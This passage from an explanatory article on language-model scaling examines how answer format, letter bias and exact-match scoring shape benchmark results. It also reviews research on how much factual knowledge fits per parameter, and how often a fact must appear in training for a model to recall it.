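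*The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) reports a strong bias towards the letter A in every model it covers. The bias was strongest in GPT-2, which got nearly every question right when the answer was A and nearly every other question wrong. If A was correct for about a fifth of Marín's questions, the same bias would explain both the flat line and the scores below chance. Counting how often each model chose each letter would show whether this is the cause, but Marín gives no such count.

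A shared habit would also weaken the evidence for Marín's suggestion that the models were biased towards wrong answers. A single model guessing at random would get 51 or fewer of 250 questions right about 5% of the time, and 48 or fewer about 2% of the time. Seven independent scores that low would be very unlikely to occur by chance, but if all seven models gave the same answers, their scores would count as only one piece of evidence.

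### Does falling loss mean confidence in wrong answers?

Marín calculated the loss from the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, but did not specify whether that answer was the option's letter or its text. If it was the letter, a loss of 3.1 corresponds to a typical probability of 4.5% on the right letter, and a loss of 2.1 to about 12%. Giving A, B, C and D a probability of 25% each would produce a loss of 1.39, which is lower than even the largest OPT model's loss.

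The improvement could therefore come entirely from learning the answer format. If a small model splits 18% of its probability evenly among the four letters and puts the rest on other tokens, such as digits or line breaks, its loss is 3.1. If a larger model splits 49% evenly among the letters, its loss is 2.1. The larger model has learned that a letter probably comes next, but nothing about mathematics. A slight preference for A would then make it answer A every time.

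Growing confidence in wrong answers would tend to push the loss up. For example, a model would have a loss of about 2.7 if it gave 90% probability to the letter it chose, divided the remaining 10% evenly among the other three and was right 20% of the time. That is higher than the loss of the largest OPT model. To show that this confidence had grown, Marín would have needed to measure the probability the models gave to the wrong answers they chose.

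If the loss was instead measured on the text of the correct option, these percentages don't apply. The loss might then have fallen because larger models were better at predicting the form of answers to mathematics questions, which are often short expressions or whole numbers. That wouldn't be evidence of confidence in wrong answers either.

### Choosing a letter or scoring the answer text

Researchers have two common ways of giving a multiple-choice question to a base model. One such question, for example, asks what the Earth's core is mainly made of and offers the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The lettered format lists all four options in the prompt and takes the most probable letter as the answer. The other format, often called cloze, puts only the question in the prompt, then adds each option after it in turn and compares the probabilities of the options' words.

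In the lettered format, a model must predict the right answer and also connect it to the letter beside it, an ability called symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example of a model that is told corn is yellow and then asked what colour corn is. The model can have this fact and still fail to connect "yellow" to its letter.

Scoring the answer text avoids the problem but has other drawbacks. Long answers are less probable than short ones because they contain more tokens, so researchers usually divide the score by length, as *Models Know Models Best* (2026) explains. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that a phrase may also score well because it is common English, whether or not it answers the question.

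Format strongly affects the scores of small base models. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 base models on the same questions in both formats. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored close to chance with letters but above chance with answer text. The strongest models scored higher with letters, and Llama 3 70B got 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with answer text.

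They also followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. Early on, its MMLU accuracy was at chance with letters but already above chance with answer text. Its score with letters began to rise only after about 400 billion training tokens. OPT and Pythia stopped training at 300 billion, so they plausibly never learned the lettered format properly, though the threshold may differ for models with other training data.

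Two sets of results for Pythia support this. *DynaMo* (2024), a paper on speeding up text generation, includes MMLU scores for seven Pythia models, presumably based on answer letters, since researchers nearly always score MMLU that way. Gu and colleagues scored two of the same sizes on the answer text. Both used five examples in the prompt.

| Pythia model | MMLU in *DynaMo* | MMLU scored on answer text, Gu and colleagues |
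|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| 6.9 billion | 26.4% | 37.7% |

In *DynaMo*, all seven models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters scored between 24.3% and 27.0%, and their humanities scores were just as flat, at 24% to 27%. If size makes no difference even on history and law questions in this format, flat mathematics scores can't show that knowledge in particular has stopped growing. When the software scored the answer text, accuracy rose by almost seven points between the two sizes. (Gu and colleagues list the 6.9-billion-parameter model as 6.7 billion, its earlier name.)

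Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, found an even lower MMLU score than Marín's. Pythia models below 410 million parameters got less than 10% on one group of questions, which contained more reasoning and mathematics than the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that these questions were harder for Pythia. But a model that guesses at random still has a 25% chance of being right, so difficulty alone can't explain a score below 10%, and something must have drawn the models towards particular wrong options.

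*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) checks for a letter preference by asking each question twice, with the options in reverse order the second time. A model that knows the answer will switch letters, while a model that always chooses A won't.

Marín's mathematics scores probably wouldn't have risen much with model size even in a better format. Most of the questions need working out, and on two of the three subjects Gopher showed no improvement with size up to 280 billion parameters. The format may explain why the scores were so low and uniform, but the difficulty of the mathematics is enough to explain why they didn't rise.

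### OPT and Pythia on free-response trivia

Closed-book trivia avoids both the lettered format and the mathematics.

Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested two of the OPT sizes that Marín used. With five examples in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model answered 21.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly and the 30-billion-parameter model 39.4%, a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters. GPT-3's average gain was similar, at 20 points, though the scores are not directly comparable because Chen and colleagues accepted answers that overlapped closely with a reference answer. Both OPT models are larger than the 1 to 2 billion parameters beyond which, according to Marín's advice, growth is no longer useful.

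*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested four OPT models, from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from a database of facts, such as who directed a film or where a person was born. Overall accuracy clearly improved with size, but mostly on questions about well-known subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a much larger GPT-3 model scored 19%. These small gains come closest to the knowledge ceiling Marín described, but they apply to obscure facts rather than to knowledge in general.

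The evidence for Pythia is similar but less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues found that models below 410 million parameters scored close to zero on TriviaQA, while larger ones did better, especially on questions about subjects that appeared often in the training text. Biderman and colleagues tested Pythia on TriviaQA at many points during training and found that accuracy improved mainly in the larger models.

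Pythia's TriviaQA scores in *DynaMo* would support Marín if taken alone, but they probably reflect answer format as well as recall. Accuracy rises from 0.2% at 70 million parameters to 12.0% at 1 billion, then drops to 6.2% at 1.4 billion and recovers only to 8.9% at 6.9 billion. The paper also tests modified versions that start from the Pythia weights and have extra layers for predicting several tokens at once. Those versions improve at every step over the same range, from 14.2% at about 1 billion parameters to 33.6% at about 7 billion. The additional training is unlikely to have taught the largest model answers to a quarter of the questions, so the original models had probably stored many of these facts but wrote answers in a form that the exact match scoring rejected.

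Larger models also do better on multiple-choice science questions. Biderman and colleagues gave all eight Pythia models ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school questions that includes the one about the Earth's core. The software they used scores the answer text on this test. Accuracy rose with each increase in size, from 37% at 70 million parameters to 61% at 1.4 billion and 70% at 12 billion. Some of these questions require reasoning as well as recall, so this is weaker evidence about factual recall than TriviaQA.

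The advice also doesn't hold for GPT-Neo, one of the families Marín included without testing. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that GPT-Neo's accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. BLOOM, a multilingual family, showed the same trend on TriviaQA.

### Loss and accuracy on the same test

Marín's warning about loss is much better supported than the claim about knowledge. Loss fell on all three tests, but accuracy rose on only one. On question pairs, loss fell by 16% while accuracy stayed around 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so anyone who saw only the loss curves would have expected progress. That mismatch doesn't depend on whether mathematics counts as knowledge or procedure, or on what the models were learning as their loss fell. With 250 questions per test, Marín could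 have missed a gain of a few points, but not one like the rise in arithmetic, which was far too large to be sampling noise. Developers who want to know whether a larger model will do better on a particular task therefore have to measure accuracy on that task, as Marín recommends.

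## Why does factual recall depend on parameter count?

Unrelated facts take up room in a model's weights because none of them helps to work out the others. Suppose a model has to learn the founding years of 1,000 companies, and each could be any of 500 years. There are 500^1,000 possible lists of answers, and each list requires different weights, so the weights have to store 1,000 × log₂ 500 bits, or about 9,000. Another 1,000 companies would take another 9,000 bits. A method for addition doesn't grow with the number of problems, since the same steps work for any two whole numbers.

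This counting argument only gives a minimum. Experiments with invented facts show how close trained models come to it, and experiments with real facts show which ones a model stores when it can't store them all.

### Counting bits in invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. They chose the details at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. Each detail chosen from D equally likely values contains log₂ D bits.

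| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | Determined by the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

A model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names belong to someone. For a million people, this adds log₂ 160, or 7.3 bits, per person, bringing the total for their biographies to about 55 million bits.

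A model that is unsure of a detail gets credit for part of it. If it gives the right birth city a probability of 0.5, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it has stored 6.64 of the 7.64 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over all 200 cities, it has stored nothing. For n people, the total is:

stored bits = n × (log₂ 160,000,000 − name loss) + n × (47.59 − detail loss)

Each loss is the cross-entropy in bits, summed over the tokens of the name or the details, leaving out the stock phrases around the facts, and averaged over people. Even a perfect model has a name loss of log₂ n, since it can't predict whose biography comes next. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, apart from some small terms, no model could reach these losses on random biographies with fewer bits in its weights. The knowledge capacity, in bits per parameter, is the number of stored bits divided by the parameter count.

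"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" trained models of GPT-2's design, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on 10,000 to 10 million biographies. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, usually in different words, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly all of their dataset if holding it took no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 30 million parameters are enough for a million biographies. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

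The capacity of 2 bits per parameter hardly depended on the model's depth or width, and it also held for the designs used in the Llama and Mistral models. Mixture-of-experts models stored only 1.3 times less per total parameter, although they use only a small share of their weights for each token. Rounding every weight to 8 bits after training made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

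Stored information is only useful if the model can use it to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the finished models further on questions about half of the people, such as when someone was born, and then asked about the other half. The models could answer from nearly everything they had stored, although those at the limit of their capacity lost about a sixth of their accuracy. Answering this well required training on varied wordings of each biography. Models trained on one fixed wording per biography stored almost as many bits, but earlier work by the same researchers had found that such models could answer almost no questions about the people described.

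### Do other experiments agree?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, reported a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, but they measured raw storage. They trained small models on strings of random tokens and calculated how much the trained model shortened a description of those strings. A model scores well on this measure if it can continue a string it has seen before, even if it can't find a person's employer from their name or recognize the same fact in another sentence. Multiplying the figure by a parameter count is therefore not a sound way to estimate how many questions a model can answer.

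Storing each weight at higher precision increased capacity only slightly. Morris and colleagues measured 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which models memorized random labels. Capacity again rose almost in proportion to size, but at only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The proportional relationship is therefore more robust than any particular value for bits per parameter.

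Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts from a table of 10 million companies, including their founding dates and registered capital. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn while answering at least 95% exactly. Capacity rose linearly with the number of parameters outside the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million of these parameters correctly predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million.

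Repetition was just as necessary as in the biographies. Models learned almost no facts to that standard in fewer than about 35 passes through the data, and capacity levelled off only at around 1,000 passes. Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters, or 67 per fact, to memorize the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes. At the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found after 100 exposures, 67 parameters would hold four birth dates. Either Lu's models stored facts less efficiently or the estimate is loose, which would not be surprising because it extrapolates from models of at most half a billion parameters.

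Facts that a person could derive also took up room. Lu and colleagues trained models on the longitudes of companies and the differences between pairs of those longitudes. A model that had learned to subtract would have needed little extra room for the differences, but these models learned no more than when the differences came from unrelated companies. The derivability test therefore identifies facts that a model could avoid storing, though the model may store them anyway.

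The most surprising result is that the width a transformer needed to memorize random facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, October 2026). A transformer is the design that nearly all language models use, and its width is the length of the list of numbers for each token. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures. For the largest set, 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table were enough.

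Those 4,617 parameters can't have held the facts by themselves. Each fact in the largest set has one of 16,640 possible objects, which takes 14 bits to specify, so the set contains about 700,000 bits. Storing them there would take 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must have been in the embedding table, which had a separate row for every subject and object and made up 99% of the model. Counting all the parameters, Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest sets, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

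Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of subjects from 9,216 to 144, with more relations for each. The embedding table then had far fewer rows, and the necessary width rose from 6 to about 46. The wider model still held about 1.8 bits per parameter overall, even though nearly three-quarters of its parameters were outside the table. These totals don't support Basareh and colleagues' suggestion that large language models may have substantially more capacity than earlier estimates indicate. A large model also has a fixed vocabulary, so it doesn't gain a new row of weights for each new company or person.

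| Experiment | What the models memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues, six largest sets | Random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 |

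### What could 7 billion parameters hold?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store, because there are roughly 500 possible years between 1500 and 2025. At 9 bits each, the model could store about 1.6 billion founding years after 1,000 exposures to each, or about 780 million after 100.

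These totals leave out the organisations' names, which would take a lot of space to store. But 9 bits per founding year is an overestimate if some years are more likely than others. For example, if 90% of the organisations were founded in the last 100 years and the rest in the 400 years before that, spread evenly within each period, a founding year would contain only about 7.3 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, though they did not measure that knowledge. They estimate that these sources contain at most 20.5 billion words, so the comparison assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

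Even if they are right, a real 7-billion-parameter model won't recall all of Wikipedia, because many of its facts appear only a few times in the training text. Recall also depends on the rest of the training text. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the text consisted of biographies that almost never repeated, and the rest contained the useful facts. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models' capacity for these facts fell about 20-fold. When a special token was added to the start of each useful biography, capacity fell only about twofold, apparently because the models learned which text was worth memorizing.

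### Common facts come first

If capacity is proportional to size, a model with ten times the parameters should be able to store about ten times as many facts. But GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by only about 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. The additional facts a larger model stores are mostly rarer, and trivia questions are seldom about the rarest facts.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* measured how accuracy varies with how often a fact appears in the training data. For each trivia question, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.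 Size also mattered for common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter model.

The counts are approximate. When the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about rare facts might also be inherently harder, so the researchers ran two further tests.

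One experiment compared the models with people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, so those questions were not harder in themselves. The other experiment trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those that had few. Compared with a correlation, this is much stronger evidence that the documents themselves produce the recall. However, the deletions removed about 30% of the training text and so shortened the second run.

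Why would a model leave out a rare fact when it has room? Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, point to what training rewards. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so a bit of capacity is best spent wherever it lowers that average most. Storing one bit of a fact lowers the loss in proportion to the fact's frequency, f. Spending the bit on general web text also helps, but by less and less as the model grows. If the loss on web text follows a formula with a size term A/P^α, where P is the parameter count, the model should store a fact only when

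f > f*, where f* is proportional to 1/P^(α + 1)

Here f* is the threshold frequency. To test the idea, they mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero until models reached a certain size, then quickly rose above 60%. This size was smaller when the biographies made up more of the mixture.

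Longer training did not remove the threshold. When biographies made up a fifth of the training text, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could have stored 140 million bits, and the biographies contained only about 15 million. A fact's share of the training text can therefore matter more than its total number of exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only on biographies, so their figure of 1,000 exposures need not hold for models trained on the web.

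The threshold f* also fell with size at close to the predicted rate. In an experiment with biographies of different frequencies, it was proportional to 1/P^1.15, while the exponent predicted from the loss curve on web text was 1.28. A model ten times as large could learn facts roughly 14 times as rare. On PopQA, the set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, Gu, Lyu and colleagues found a similar trend in three families of open models, though the rate differed between families. They used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency.

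If all the facts are equally common, accuracy in recalling them can jump with model size, just as it can for addition. A trivia test averages over facts with very different frequencies, which models begin to recall at different sizes, so the overall score rises steadily.

### A formula for recall

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from energy, with 8.6 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier, and a language model rated its relevance. They multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1. The lead author co-founded the checking service, so the other authors validated it. The service agreed with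 human reviewers on 94% of ratings and never accepted an invented reference.

The formula comes from treating recall as a signal that has to stand out from noise. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model represents more facts than it has independent directions for, so the facts overlap. Retrieving one also picks up some of the others as noise.
2. With n usable dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√n. Smith and colleagues take this as the noise level, though the total noise also depends on how many other facts interfere.
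3. They assume that a fact's signal is a power of its frequency, f^u, and that a model recalls the fact when f^u > 1/√n.
4. They assume that n grows as a power of the parameter count, P^v.
5. They assume that the k-th most common fact on a topic has a frequency proportional to S^w/k^z, where S is the number of published works on the topic. In OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, they measured z at about 1.23 for concepts, but they could not measure it for the facts in a model's training data.
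6. Solving for k gives the number of facts the model can recall, which is proportional to P^(v/2uz) × S^(w/z).

This result is a power law, and it has no upper limit, whereas quality can't exceed 1. Smith and colleagues therefore put the logarithm of the power law into a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1:

quality = sigmoid(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

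They describe this last step as motivated by the argument but not derived from it. The exponents u, v and w also can't be checked separately, because only their combined effects can be measured from the data.

They fitted the formula to 16 dense models, which use all their weights for every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With P in billions, the fit gave a = 1.48, b = 0.46 and c = −5.19. Increasing the number of parameters 10-fold therefore raises the quality as much as increasing the number of published works about 1,600-fold. The table shows the fitted formula's values for three topics.

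| Topic | Published works | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8,504,910 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Malaria prevention | 13,463 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and the number of works adds 18 percentage points. Smith and colleagues also report that 74% to 94% of the variance is explained within individual families, but those figures come from straight lines through the average scores of only three to six models each, and a line through three points can easily fit well by chance. They should be compared with the 79% that one line explains across the average scores of all 16 models.

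Much of the remaining variation comes from training. The Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32, but the Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.05 (without its thinking mode). The models chose which references to list, so they could list the ones they recall most accurately. A test that asked for particular papers would probably give lower scores and might give a different curve.

Citation counts also support the role of frequency, without relying on the formula. Among the real papers that the models listed, the median number of citations fell as the models grew, from 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. If papers with more citations appear more often in training text, we would expect this drop from larger models that can also recall rarer papers.

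The signal-to-noise argument and Gu, Lyu and colleagues' argument about training explain the threshold differently, but both imply that it falls as a power of model size. The recall scores therefore can't show which explanation is right.

### When does accuracy follow a straight line?

Smith and colleagues' formula fits recall that rises in a straight line against the logarithm of model size, because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight. The choice of test questions can explain this straight-line rise, but the formula can't, because Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid.

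Suppose a model recalls every fact above a threshold frequency f*, and f* is proportional to 1/P^κ. Accuracy is then the share of questions about facts more common than f*. Each tenfold increase in size lowers log₁₀ f* by κ. If the questions are spread evenly over the logarithm of frequency, every such step adds the same number of correct answers, and accuracy rises in a straight line:

gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in size = κ/W

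W is the number of powers of ten that the questions' frequencies span. With κ = 1.15, the gain would be 23 percentage points if W were 5 and 38 points if W were 3.

A power law of frequencies is not enough to produce this line. If the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/k^s, the number of facts with frequencies above the cutoff f* is proportional to P^(κ/s). Li argues that a power law is enough, but mistakenly claims that this number grows logarithmically.

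In this example, there are a million facts, with s = 1 and κ = 1, so a model ten times as large recalls ten times as many facts. The table shows how the same four models would score on three tests. Two tests have questions spread evenly over log frequency, and the third uses facts drawn at random from the whole list.

| Relative size | Facts known | Even spread, all facts | Even spread, without the 100 most common | Random draw |
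|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 67% | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 83% | 75% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two tests give straight lines with different slopes, about 17 and 25 points per tenfold increase. The third gives a curve that stays near zero and then rises steeply, although the models and their knowledge are the same in all three. Drawing questions in proportion to how often facts appear would also give a straight line here, but only because s is exactly 1. With a larger s, the most common facts would make up more of the test, and the curve would flatten as models grew. Li's test has 200 questions at each of seven levels of obscurity, which is close to an even spread, so its straight line is partly a result of how the test was designed.

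TriviaQA's questions are less evenly spread. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* shows that they mostly concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Accuracy should rise fastest while the threshold passes through that range and more slowly afterwards. This could partly explain why GPT-3's trivia accuracy grew more slowly over its last step.

Real thresholds are far less sharp than this model assumes. BLOOM's largest model correctly answered a quarter of the questions that had around 10 relevant documents and missed many that had 10,000. Some facts are easier to guess, some appear in clearer sentences, and the document counts contain errors. This blurring leaves the line straight if the questions cover a much wider range of frequencies than the blur does. Otherwise, it reduces the line's slope below κ/W.

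BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts, measured on Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, rose almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of its size. The slope was so shallow that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people who could read the relevant text, whereas a sharp threshold would cross the same narrow range of accuracy within about a hundredfold increase in size. The same paper's introduction gives 10^15 parameters as an example of the size needed for competitive accuracy on rare facts. With a slope this shallow, a small change in the fitted line or the target accuracy changes the estimate by several powers of ten, so neither number is a useful forecast.

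## Why does arithmetic accuracy jump at some sizes and stall at others?

Scoring by exact match can make a gradual improvement look like a jump, because an answer with one wrong digit scores zero. But part of GPT-3's jump in addition accuracy remains after correcting for this, and two models of the same size can differ in whether they learn a working method. Accuracy stalls when factors such as training and how the model splits numbers into tokens matter more than size.

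### One wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong

If a model gets each digit of a k-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q^k.

| Chance of getting each digit right (q) | Three-digit answer | Five-digit answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 32.8% |
| 0.95 | 85.7% | 77.4% |

When q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, accuracy on five-digit answers rises about tenfold. At q = 0.2, accuracy would be 0.03%, and a model would score zero on a test of 2,000 problems more often than not.

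In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that this effect produces most of the sudden jumps that Wei, Tay and colleagues had called emergent abilities. They assumed the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of model size. The probability of a correct token is e^(−loss), so accuracy on an answer of k tokens is e^(−k × loss). The table shows an invented example in which the loss per digit halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

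| Relative size | Loss per digit | Each digit right | Whole five-digit answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 13.5% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 36.8% | 0.9 |

As models grow, the number of wrong digits falls steadily from the start, while exact-match accuracy stays near zero for the first two sizes and then climbs.

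Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as q^k predicts.

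They found a similar pattern in BIG-bench, a large collection of contributed tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified in it appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy can jump for a different reason than exact match, because a model's answer becomes correct as soon as the right option is the most probable one, even if the probabilities have barely changed.

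### Does the scoring explain the whole jump?

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One weakness is that the paper's test included no models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, where most of GPT-3's rise in addition accuracy happened. The four models tested had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

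Brown and colleagues' scores for all eight GPT-3 sizes allow a stricter check. If accuracy is e^(−k × loss), then −ln(accuracy) equals k times the loss per digit. If the loss also follows a power law, −ln(accuracy) should shrink by the same percentage with every doubling of model size, however many digits the answers have. On three-digit addition, it shrank by about 5% per doubling between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, then by 49% per doubling between 6.7 billion and 13 billion, and by 48% per doubling between 13 billion and 175 billion.

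A smooth power law combined with exact-match scoring therefore can't produce GPT-3's curve, so the models' accuracy on individual digits must also have begun to improve much faster at around 7 billion parameters. This doesn't prove that the underlying skill jumped, because if a model always writes its most probable digit, accuracy on a single digit can rise suddenly for the same reason multiple-choice accuracy can.

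The formula also assumes that errors in different digits are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are not. A missed carry, for example, can make several digits wrong. The accuracy on individual digits therefore doesn't determine how many whole answers are right. Suppose a model gets every digit right on 80% of five-digit answers and every digit wrong on the rest. Each digit is right 80% of the time, but exact match accuracy is also 80%, instead of the 33% in the table.

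Whole-answer accuracy is the measure that matters to anyone who needs a correct total. If a model got 95% of digits right and its errors were independent, it would get almost a quarter of five-digit answers wrong. Edit distance is more useful for detecting progress in models that can't yet do the task.

Some jumps also remain under smooth metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. MMLU accuracy stayed at chance until the loss on the training text fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The average probability of the correct option, which has no built-in threshold, followed the same pattern.

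Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of the four options. The score began to improve earlier, but until the loss fell to 2.2 it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving every option a probability of 25%. An overconfident model can improve its Brier score simply by becoming less confident in its wrong answers.

These results show that changing the metric doesn't remove every jump, but they are weaker evidence about arithmetic. The rise on MMLU may partly reflect models learning the multiple-choice format. Accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems began to rise at about the same loss, but Du and colleagues scored that test only by exact match.

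### Two models of the same size can differ

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with different random seeds show that a curve with only one training run per size can be misleading. The table lists the tasks they used.

| Task | Model sizes | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to 35 digits, tested on 40 | Widths 64 to 768 with 6 layers; 1 to 12 layers at width 512 | 200 |
| Counting from one number to another, with up to 30 steps in training and 60 in the test | Widths 64 to 1,024 with 4 layers; 1 to 8 layers at width 512 | 250 |
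| Turning English statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers at width 512 | 80 |
| MMLU, after resetting some final layers of Qwen2.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 80 (an appendix gives 20 for the larger model) |

The models for the first three tasks were tiny. The addition models of varying width had about 0.3 to 42 million parameters outside the embedding table, by the usual estimate of 12 × layers × width².

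In a hypothetical example, five model sizes have 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chances of learning a method. A model scores 90% if it learns the method and 5% if it doesn't. The average score over many seeds rises evenly with size, from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a team that trains one model of each size sees only scores of 5% or 90%. It has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, at a size determined by luck. In most of the remaining outcomes, a larger model fails to learn the method after a smaller one has learned it.

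Exact-match scoring alone doesn't explain this variation. Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models using the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes smoothly as a model's probabilities change. The runs still formed two clusters wherever exact match had clearly divided them.

The experiments also showed a real minimum size for learning addition. Successful runs appeared abruptly when the models reached three layers or a width of 128. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so the size at which a published curve jumps may be well above the smallest size at which a model can learn the skill.

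Luck can also make accuracy stall or even fall as models grow. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the models got wider. Among the runs that learned to count, accuracy kept improving with width, but fewer runs learned to count at intermediate widths. A developer with only one model per size might conclude that the extra width had damaged the skill, when it had only made the model less likely to learn it.

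### What does a model compute when it adds or subtracts?

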